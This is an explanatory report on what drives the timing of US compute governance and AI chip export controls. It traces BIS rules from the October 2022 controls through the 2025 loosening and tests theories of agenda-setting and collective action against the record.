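# What drives the political timing of compute governance and AI chip export controls

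## What is compute governance, and how do scholars explain when governments act?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through its hardware. Governments control or track the chips that AI runs on, or limit what developers may do with them. "Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, usually counted in operations. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs, such as those in Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell lines. Most of the policy so far is American, and most of it concerns China. American firms such as Nvidia design the leading chips, and US law also applies to foreign factories that use American tools or software.

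Since October 2022 the US government has tightened its chip rules, loosened them and tightened them again. The timing of these decisions needs explaining because a government worried about advanced AI, or about a rival's access to it, could in principle act at almost any point. Timing also matters in practice because of the sequencing problem, which is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late, when action may be harder or no longer possible.

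### Why chips are easier to control than software

Developers build AI systems out of data, algorithms and compute. No government can recall data or algorithms once someone has copied them, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and install. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute a good target for policy. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can withhold them from a buyer, and quantifiable, so a regulator can count them and add up their performance. Finally, very few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre scale and below, Samsung held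 the rest, and several other steps in the supply chain had fewer than three suppliers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. The goods on the group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Judged only by the number of manufacturers, chips should be easier to govern than reactor parts. But AI chips also have an enormous civilian market, which gives their sellers a much stronger reason to resist controls.

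Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits to compute governance. Better algorithms yield the same capability from less compute. Some narrow systems could be dangerous without needing much compute, and controls give buyers a motive to smuggle chips or build substitutes. A finished model can run on comparatively few machines and be copied as files. Compute governance is therefore strongest before and during the training of the largest models and weakest once those models have spread. A rule introduced after they spread is much less effective than the same rule would have been a year earlier, which is part of why timing matters more here than in most regulation.

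### Three instruments and whom they bind

An export control forbids sending an item to certain countries or users without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. They apply to sellers, including chip designers, server builders and distributors. They also apply to foreign resellers, because the United States holds that its law still covers the goods after they leave the country.

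The rules classify chips by performance. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is roughly a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the seller meets a list of conditions. Faster chips face a presumption of denial, meaning BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows exceptional grounds.

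Export controls based on a performance threshold encourage chipmakers to design products that fall just below it. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes how Nvidia did this. After BIS controlled the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS controlled those a year later, and Nvidia announced the H20. BIS has to decide whether to control each redesigned chip, so chip rules tend to come in series, and the timing of some rules reflects engineering as much as politics.

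Buyers can also use chips over a network, for example by renting them in a data centre abroad. For years, controls on shipments did little about this remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a BIS rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in aggregate to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 570 chips rated at the 21,000 TPP ceiling, a small installation by current standards.

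A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer or model comes under legal duties, such as notifying the government of a training run or sharing the results of safety tests. It binds AI developers within the regulator's own jurisdiction and does not restrict the chip trade. By 2024, 10<sup>26</sup> operations had become a common standard; Belfield estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used about a fifth of that. Regulators would rather tie duties to what a model can do, but they often learn this only after training, while a developer knows its planned compute in advance. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a threshold covering only the leading models today will cover much smaller firms in a few years. Many thresholds would also have missed "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier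 but gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Ball favors regulating firms instead of models.

Chip tracking, the newest of the instruments, means checking where chips are, who holds them and what they are doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods, from paper trails and site visits to audits of cloud providers. One of the more promising methods measures how long a chip takes to answer a query from a trusted server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The method works only when the chip is switched on, so it helps little during shipping and storage.

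Tracking requirements would apply to exporters and data-centre operators, but they currently cover few of them. Data centres in one BIS pre-approval programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, while existing record-keeping rules do not require others to do the same. This leaves a gap in export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls depend on governments being able to verify end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent compute, but do not provide the means to do so. A government can therefore adopt a chip control years before it can enforce it. Funding is part of the problem, and Avellar and Grunewald think the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal 2027 would still leave the agency short. They also estimate that each of their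 methods could be working within about a year. If they are right, technical unreadiness explains only a little of the delay in adopting them.

### How the United States makes a chip rule

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill to which members often attach other measures. The reform act exempts export controls from the usual federal rule-making requirements of advance notice, public comment, and a delay before the rule takes effect. BIS can therefore enforce a rule on the day it publishes it, as it did on 15 January 2026.

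A rule that is published quickly can still take months to draft. In *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how BIS produced the October 2022 rule. BIS received information from the National Security Council, the president's security staff, in January 2022 and began drafting that spring. It drew on public comments it had collected in 2018, took technical advice from the Energy Department and an industry committee, and had six other departments review the text before releasing the rule on 7 October. Partly to keep buyers from stockpiling, BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the comment period ends.

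CRS is less sure that the secrecy works, since drafting takes time, firms may guess that a control is coming, and temporary licences can let sales continue after a control takes effect. Because drafting took half a year, whatever prompted the October 2022 rule must have been on officials' minds by that spring. An event in September could have changed the release date, but it could not have been the reason for writing the rule.

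Undoing a rule takes even less effort. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in its last days in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove most of the text until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which requirements still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told them that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered firms outside China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this requirement dates from November 2023.

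The H200 decision happened in the reverse order, with the president announcing it before BIS issued the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the government. The BIS rule followed 38 days later. CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds the arrangement legally doubtful, because the 2018 act forbids fees in connection with export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The courts are still a weak check, because it is unclear who could bring a case. The chip companies arguably have standing, but they have little interest in winning, since the government could respond by refusing the licences.

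The decision to act does not necessarily lie with BIS, either. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule of November 2026, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is strange wording for an agency presenting its own regulation, and it suggests that anyone seeking the cause of a chip rule should look to the White House and other departments before BIS.

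Congress follows a different schedule. A statute needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A bill about chips alone rarely gets floor time, but the NDAA gets it every year, which is why it became the vehicle for the chip measures of 2026. Its calendar is slow and fairly regular. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 4 June 2026, and a vote of the full House was expected by the July recess (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

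Some members of Congress have tried to make export licensing go through the slower legislative process. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by joint resolution. Decisions that now take a president a few weeks would then each require a law.

Executive action and legislation follow different timetables. Executive decisions can come in any week and can closely track the president's other business, including trade talks. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) sees a growing use of export controls as a foreign policy tool in 2025 and early 2026, whereas their main purpose had previously been security. Statutes cluster around the defence bill, so if a concern is raised in January, members have to stay interested until the autumn or find another bill. Statutes are also harder to reverse. When a scandal leads to an agency rule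 within weeks but no statute within the year, the reason may be procedure rather than a lack of concern.

### Four theories of timing

Political scientists have several accounts of why governments act when they do. They did not develop these accounts with chips in mind, so the predictions below are applications of their ideas to this case.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers the most widely used explanation of when governments act. It describes three streams of activity that run largely independently of each other. In the problem stream, statistics, sudden events or complaints about existing programmes lead people to see a condition as a problem that calls for action. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine solutions, often for years, and discard those that look unworkable or unacceptable. The political stream consists of the public mood,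 pressure from organised interests and changes of government. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and "policy entrepreneurs" are the people who use it to join the three. Windows can open unexpectedly or on a schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) provides a scheduled window each year.

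Kingdon's theory predicts that most new chip rules will be old proposals. A shocking event should not produce a rule if no proposal is ready, and a good proposal should not be adopted until the politics are favorable. However, an observer can find three streams behind almost any decision after it has happened, so testing the theory requires checking dates. The theory gains support if the proposal existed well before the event that supposedly caused it, and loses some if officials invented the measure in response to the event.

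In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively uncommon, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated in a place or community, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. Such an event moves a problem up the political agenda and gives outsiders a chance to challenge the interests that had kept it low. It does not guarantee a new law, and Birkland found that much depends on whether an organised group is ready to argue for change in response.

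People who work on AI risk often speak of a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger seem real to the public or to officials. This is close to Birkland's idea, but few events in AI may fit it well. Capabilities improve release by release, and developers often learn of an alarming result before anyone else, so the event is neither sudden nor known to everyone at once. If Birkland is right, chip rules should follow visible incidents, such as the exposure of a smuggling ring, more readily than they follow gradual progress in model capabilities. Tightening the rules without such an incident would be evidence against his idea.

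Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes policy as long periods of stability broken by sudden change, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Officials can attend to only a few issues at a time. They leave the rest to small communities of specialists, agencies and firms that share an understanding of the issue and adjust policy in small steps. This arrangement breaks down when the public image of the issue changes, or when opponents of the arrangement find a different committee, agency or level of government that shares their view. Attention then draws more attention, and policy can change more in a year than in the previous twenty.

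If this account is right, chip rules should show many technical amendments and a few large breaks. Each break should follow a change in the policy's image, such as from trade to national security, or in its venue, such as from BIS to Congress or the White House. The new policy should then settle. Repeated reversals within a few years would fit the theory poorly, unless the break is still under way and no stable community has yet formed around chip policy.

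Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some groups lobby the government and others don't. A member of a group will pay for a campaign alone only if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the campaign costs. Suppose a rule change is worth a billion dollars in total and campaigning for it costs five million. A company that stands to gain 60 per cent of the total will pay for the campaign itself. If the same billion is spread evenly over a million citizens, each stands to gain only a thousand dollars and does better to hope that others will act. Small groups with concentrated interests therefore organise, and large groups with diffuse interests mostly do not, even when the large group has more at stake in total.

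Chip controls impose their costs on a handful of sellers and spread their benefits, if they work, over a whole population. If Olson's argument is right, governments will delay controls, grant exemptions and loosen rules in ordinary times, when few people are watching. They will tighten controls only when public attention is unusually high or another concentrated interest wants them to, such as security agencies or firms that compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Chip sellers can therefore lose without contradicting the theory, and a case in which they lobbied hard and lost is informative only if it is clear who opposed them.

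### Which events federal documents on AI mention

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) applied part of Kingdon's scheme to American AI policy. He examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government had collected on AI.gov, all from 2016 to 2020, before the October 2022 chip rule. They were strategies, technical reports, budget papers and statements of principle. He labelled the problems, solutions and focusing events mentioned in each paragraph, across about 2,300 pages. He sorted the events into "traditional" ones (geopolitical and military developments, technical advances, wins by AI at games, adoption by industry, warnings from experts) and "transformative" ones (protests, scandals and disasters).

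Forty of the 63 documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96 per cent of the 274 mentions of focusing events were of traditional ones. Biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes were widely reported in those years but barely appeared in the documents. The documents mentioned policy problems far more often than events of any kind, 4,689 times in all. Thirteen documents mentioned public opinion as a factor of interest.

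This evidence is limited. The documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, and Schiff allows that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in agency reports. He did all the labelling himself, with no second reader to check it, and used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. The events a report cites are also weak evidence of what influenced its authors. Still, executive agencies write the chip rules, and the events they cited were economic, technical and geopolitical. That should lower the expectation that a scandal about harm to ordinary people will lead them to restrict chips.

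Schiff also counted 37 documents that discussed geopolitics, but it was the leading theme in only four, while innovation led in 40. So as late as 2020, federal agencies presented AI chiefly as an economic opportunity. Restrictions that treat AI chips as a matter of national security would mark the kind of change of image that Baumgartner and Jones associate with a break.

### The main decisions, 2022 to 2026

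The table lists the main federal decisions on AI chips, together with the US order and the EU law that set compute thresholds.

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | GAO |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS releases two rules revising and extending the 2022 controls | GAO |
| October 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 sets reporting duties above a compute threshold | Sastry and colleagues |
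| 2024 | The EU adopts its AI Act, which includes a compute threshold | Belfield |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more Chinese entities | CRS |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | CRS |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Ball |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | CRS |
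| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | BIS lifts licence requirements on chip-design software for China | CRS |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 and AMD MI308 sales to China, with 15 per cent of proceeds for the US government | CRS |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Pillsbury |
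| 14 January 2026 | President Trump imposes a 25 per cent import tariff on certain advanced chips | CRS |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review | BIS |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China | Greenberg Traurig |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's remote-access rule takes effect and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

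## Why did the United States restrict AI chips in 2022, before public alarm about AI?

BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No AI accident or public campaign had prompted them. A small group of officials had been preparing the controls since the start of the Biden administration, and several have since explained the timing in speeches and interviews.

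### What BIS restricted, and its stated reasons

*The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) is by Martijn Rasser, who worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. It divides the rule into five parts. One part stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Another stopped American firms from selling China equipment for making advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations. A third barred Americans without a licence from servicing advanced production lines in Chinese factories, and a fourth cut off American components for Chinese companies trying to build their own equipment. The last covered foreign-made supplies for Chinese supercomputers and for 28 organisations that BIS already restricted.

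The chip control applied only to chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, as Gregory Allen explains in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The second condition excluded fast chips meant for single machines, such as games consoles, but covered those that data centres connect to train large AI models. BIS also used the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad. The rule covers products that foreign factories make with American equipment, and every advanced chip factory uses some of that equipment.

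In the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and human-rights reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run jamming and signals intelligence, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. BIS cited an "urgent need" to act to justify avoiding a procedure that would have required public comment. Yet most of the evidence it gave dates for was old. It pointed to Chinese organisations it had blacklisted in 2015, 2019 and 2021, and to an intelligence assessment from April 2021. Officials had known much of this for at least eighteen months, so the stated reasons explain the decision to make a rule better than they explain its timing in October 2022.

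The rule covered all of China because narrower controls had failed. Allen recalls that in 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Direct sales ended, but the National University of Defense Technology kept building leading supercomputers with chips bought through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to separate military buyers from civilian ones, and by 2022 the Biden administration had stopped trying to do so.

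### A plan older than the rule

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the main ideas behind the 2022 restrictions to the first Trump administration. In 2019 the administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. This had little effect, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the administration extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which showed that Washington could cut a Chinese company off from chips made in Taiwan.

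Meanwhile, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were looking for ways to keep an American lead in AI. The commission, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls on China in 2021. Several of these analysts then joined the Biden administration. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and former officials describe him as a key architect of the policy. According to The Wire China, the analysts had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start on chipmaking equipment, and the controls on AI chips grew out of that work. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, which fits the GAO's finding that BIS received information from the National Security Council that January.

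The United States was already planning export controls on China when Russia invaded Ukraine, but the invasion gave officials a chance to test such controls first. In late 2021, as Russian troops massed on the border, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Washington used the foreign direct product rule against Russia in February 2022. By September, Sullivan was citing the results as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as deny it technology.

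### Why the autumn of 2022

Nvidia was about to start selling the H100, a large improvement on the A100. In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf inferred that this was a key factor in the timing of the restrictions. Officials later confirmed this to The Wire China, saying they had wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the new chip.

A change of doctrine made the H100 more urgent than earlier chips had been. Sullivan announced it on 16 September, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Two weeks later, in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra called the aim "absolute advantage". The H100's arrival would have been a reason to worry less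 about the A100 under the old doctrine, but under the new one every H100 sold to China reduced the US lead. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, confirmed that the limit would not rise as chips improved.

Officials were also watching China's chip factories. SMIC, the country's most advanced chipmaker, began mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel. Rasser and Wolf say the equipment controls aimed to freeze Chinese production at about that level, where manufacturers switch from flat transistors to three-dimensional ones. Allen thinks the government wanted to go further and put SMIC's existing 14-nanometre line out of business. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (2026), objects that nobody in the industry still considered 14 nanometres advanced, since the leading chipmakers were already producing at 7 and 5. That is a fair objection to the official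 language, but officials had set the threshold by what China could make, and 14 nanometres was close to that limit.

The H100 explains the timing of the August licence orders better than that of the October rule. According to a company filing quoted in ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, the government told Nvidia on 26 August that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell the A100, the H100 and any future chip of similar performance to China. AMD received a similar order for its MI250. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that Nvidia had up to $400 million in sales at stake. The government had therefore restricted the H100 six weeks before it published the rule. The rule's schedule also supports this interpretation. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*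 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) states that the equipment controls took effect on 7 October and the AI chip controls two weeks later.

The rest of the package was still urgent in October. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, and Allen points out that a ban on those sales alone would have given its customers to Chinese designers, who had lacked the buyers they needed to catch up. The ban made sense only if those designers could not get competitive chips manufactured, in China or abroad. Chinese firms had also guessed that equipment controls were coming and were buying far more machines than they needed, so each week of delay let them stockpile more. By mid-September, restrictions aimed at three American equipment makers were public as well, according to Rhodium Group's *Running Target*.

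Three weeks after the rule's release, Rasser asked Estevez why the government had acted then. "The timing just worked out, frankly," Estevez said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He explained that the rule was very complex, and that his staff had worked on it for a while and issued it when it was ready. The H100 and the state of Chinese manufacturing explain why officials wanted a rule in 2022, while the pace of drafting probably explains why it came out on 7 October.

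Events around Taiwan may have sped up the controls. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island on 2 August, and China responded with missile launches and large air and naval exercises. Nvidia received its notice 24 days after the visit. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises created an "enabling environment" and made steps already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a response to them. His account fits the timeline, since Biden had approved the plan months earlier.

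There was also an argument for waiting. The compute behind the largest training runs was doubling about every ten months, so China's dependence on American chips might have grown with each year of delay, giving the United States more leverage. Rasser and Wolf doubted this. They argued that the best moment was hard to forecast because China hides its progress and joint research was shrinking. Researchers were also looking for methods that need less compute, and Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad. The rule left such rentals legal, which also weakened the restrictions Rasser and Wolf were defending.

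### Why the Netherlands and Japan moved later

American, Dutch and Japanese companies together supplied about 90 per cent of the world's equipment for making advanced chips. White House officials had been discussing controls with The Hague and Tokyo since Biden's inauguration, without reaching agreement. A week before the rule came out, Chhabra said it made no sense to restrict a technology if a foreign firm would simply take the market. The United States then acted alone, and Estevez gave two reasons at CNAS. The rule covered about eleven kinds of tool that only American firms made, so for the moment no foreign firm could take the market. The allies had also kept asking whether the United States would accept losses of its own, and Estevez called the rule a "down payment" that showed it had "skin in the game".

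The advantage was temporary. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could develop substitutes within months, perhaps in 2023. Because Washington had acted before its allies, it had limited time to persuade them to join the controls.

The Dutch government did not share the American view of the threat. It was willing to block exports to military users, and it already kept ASML, the dominant maker of lithography machines, from selling its most advanced model to China. The new American argument was that ordinary commercial tools make chips, which go into computers that engineers use to design weapons. Rasser and Wolf thought this link to weapons was too indirect to persuade the Dutch government without more supporting intelligence.

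Allies also stood to lose sales. ASM International earned about 16 per cent of its roughly $1.7 billion revenue in China, and expected the American rule to cost it 40 per cent of its sales there, or about 6 per cent of its total revenue. ASML earned nearly 15 per cent of its revenue in China, where its sales had doubled between 2019 and 2021. Japan was more sympathetic to the American case but had no reason to give up business that Dutch firms might keep. American officials said some allies also feared Chinese retaliation, according to a report carried by the NZ Herald. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026), Estevez recalled that some governments preferred Washington to apply its extraterritorial rule because they could then blame the Americans for the lost sales.

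The talks sped up once the rule was out. Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to impose similar controls. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect on 23 July 2023. The main Dutch licensing requirement took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rule. Until these controls took effect, Chinese factories could keep ordering many of the machines.

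Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI but was obviously following the United States. He said the government could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with Washington. American rules remained stricter on which companies and tools to restrict and on whether engineers could service machines in China, although Estevez maintains that the three countries came close to parity. The timing of the two allies' rules depended largely on the date of the American rule and the pressure that followed it, and neither ally seems to have acted because of anything new in AI.

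### What prompted the tightening of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Two events could have prompted the update of 17 October 2023. In early November 2022, weeks after the first rule, Nvidia announced the A800, a chip redesigned to stay below the rule's limit on link speed. Then, in September 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, SMIC made the processor without the most advanced lithography machines by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures on older machines. The phone embarrassed Washington, and the October rule may look like a response to it.

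The dates favour the A800 as the explanation for the broader chip limits. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), published on 29 June, had already reported that the administration was considering them. Four former officials told The Wire China that agencies had argued for months over where to set the new threshold. One of them said the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but lost to the other three agencies and the White House.

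The rule's content also fits the redesign. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, BIS now judged a chip by its total processing performance, with a limit of 4,800, and by its performance relative to its physical size. Lowering a chip's link speed no longer exempted it. The phone could still have affected the equipment controls, which BIS widened in the same package, or weakened officials who wanted a looser line. But it appeared about six weeks before the rule was released, and BIS had taken roughly half a year to draft the first rule.

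The December 2024 rule is harder to attribute to a single cause. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and extended American jurisdiction over advanced chipmaking equipment built anywhere in the world. Chinese companies had kept advancing, and members of Congress were pressing BIS to do more. News had also broken in October that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, although The Wire China connects that discovery with a separate rule on chip factories. BIS released the December rule four weeks after the presidential election and seven weeks before the handover, which suggests that officials wanted to finish it before the administration left office. But the rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, and such exemptions usually take negotiation. The end of the term may have set the date for measures that officials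 had been working on for some time.

The end of Biden's term best explains the date of the AI Diffusion Rule. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (18 December 2024) described "last-minute steps" that could cap chip sales to countries worldwide. BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. Officials feared that China was gaining access to chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Estevez says he worried less about smuggling in the Middle East than about Chinese companies renting access to data centres there.

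The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargo remained shut out. The remaining countries, about 120 according to The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, received quotas, for most of them roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over three years. Companies that passed a security review could buy far more. Estevez says the real purpose was to let a vetted company in a country with an American agreement get plenty of chips if it protected its data centres against intruders and policed remote users. The rule also required licences to export the weights, or learned parameters, of unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

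Most of the requirements were not due to apply until 15 May 2025, so only the next administration could enforce the rule, which the outgoing one had written in its last week. The next administration declined to enforce it. Officials had hurried because they were leaving office, but this also left them no time to win over the people the rule depended on.

### A window without a crowd

Kingdon's account of policy windows fits the origin of the 2022 rule well. The solution already existed in the 2020 measure against Huawei and in the work of CSET and the commission. A change of government brought advocates of that solution into office, and Chhabra acted as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur by assembling support from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. But Kingdon treats recognizing problems and designing solutions as largely separate activities, and in this case much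 the same people did both.

The timing fits Kingdon's model less well. His policy windows are supposed to close quickly, but more than twenty months passed between Biden's inauguration and the release of the rule. The officials needed the president's approval, a workable text and agreement among departments, but not public attention or a vote in Congress. The opportunity stayed open as long as the president supported them. Their deadlines came from Nvidia's production schedule and, at the end of 2024, from the electoral calendar. The Diffusion Rule looks most like Kingdon's window because the officials who wrote it knew the day their authority would end.

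Birkland's focusing events explain the timing less well. The Chinese exercises around Taiwan and the Huawei phone both come close to his definition, but work on new controls had begun before each. Part of the reason may be that so few people made the decision. These officials had intelligence reports and had studied chip supply for years, so they did not need to learn about the problem from the news. An event could still help them overcome reluctant colleagues, and the former official's remark about an "enabling environment" suggests that one did. Most of the inside accounts come from people defending their own policy, who have some reason to present it as deliberate and not as a reaction to events.

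### Did ideas about advanced AI shape the policy?

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology and a critic of the controls, gives a different explanation in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He thinks the controls grew out of compute governance, which AI safety researchers had developed as a way to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. He cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that identified compute as a key factor. He argues that in 2021 and 2022 this general concern narrowed to China and merged with a fashion in Washington for "choke point" technologies. In his account, this thinking rested on the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would gain a decisive advantage. Triolo notes that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also backed work on risks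 from advanced AI, was a major funder of CSET, and that former CSET staff helped drive the policy from inside the government.

If he is right, the 2022 rule did follow alarm about AI, but the alarm was private. Some evidence supports him. The condition on link speed singled out chips for training large models. In a discussion published by The Cipher Brief (2024), Ben Buchanan, a CSET alumnus who became the White House adviser on AI, pointed to the chip controls when he said the administration had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT. The reasons BIS gave in public do not show whether alarm about AI was a motive, since an agency that must justify a rule on national security grounds will naturally write about weapons.

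The history of the rule offers a simpler explanation than Triolo's case, much of which rests on who worked where and who funded the work. Officials began with chipmaking equipment and added AI chips later. The Trump administration had already moved against Huawei and pressed the Dutch to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and Estevez sees the Biden controls as a continuation of that work. He spent his career buying weapons for the Pentagon, and he compares advanced chips to better radar, arguing that American forces should never have to enter a fair fight. Someone with those views could support the 2022 rule without any opinion about artificial general intelligence.

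Either motive would also have led to nearly the same rule in 2022, because the chips that train large models are also used in supercomputers that simulate weapons. The motives are easier to distinguish in the Diffusion Rule, which set chip quotas for countries such as Poland and Switzerland and used training compute to decide which models needed a licence. Fear of diversion to China partly explains this design, but it is much easier to understand if officials thought that large concentrations of compute were worth controlling in any country.

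## Why were the chip controls loosened in 2025?

The Trump administration loosened the chip controls in several steps between May 2025 and January 2026, not all for the same reason. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule because it objected to the rule and the compliance deadline was two days away. It made its next concessions during trade talks with China, which could hurt American factories by withholding rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers need. The decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China is harder to explain as part of a bargain.

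### The Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status" (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

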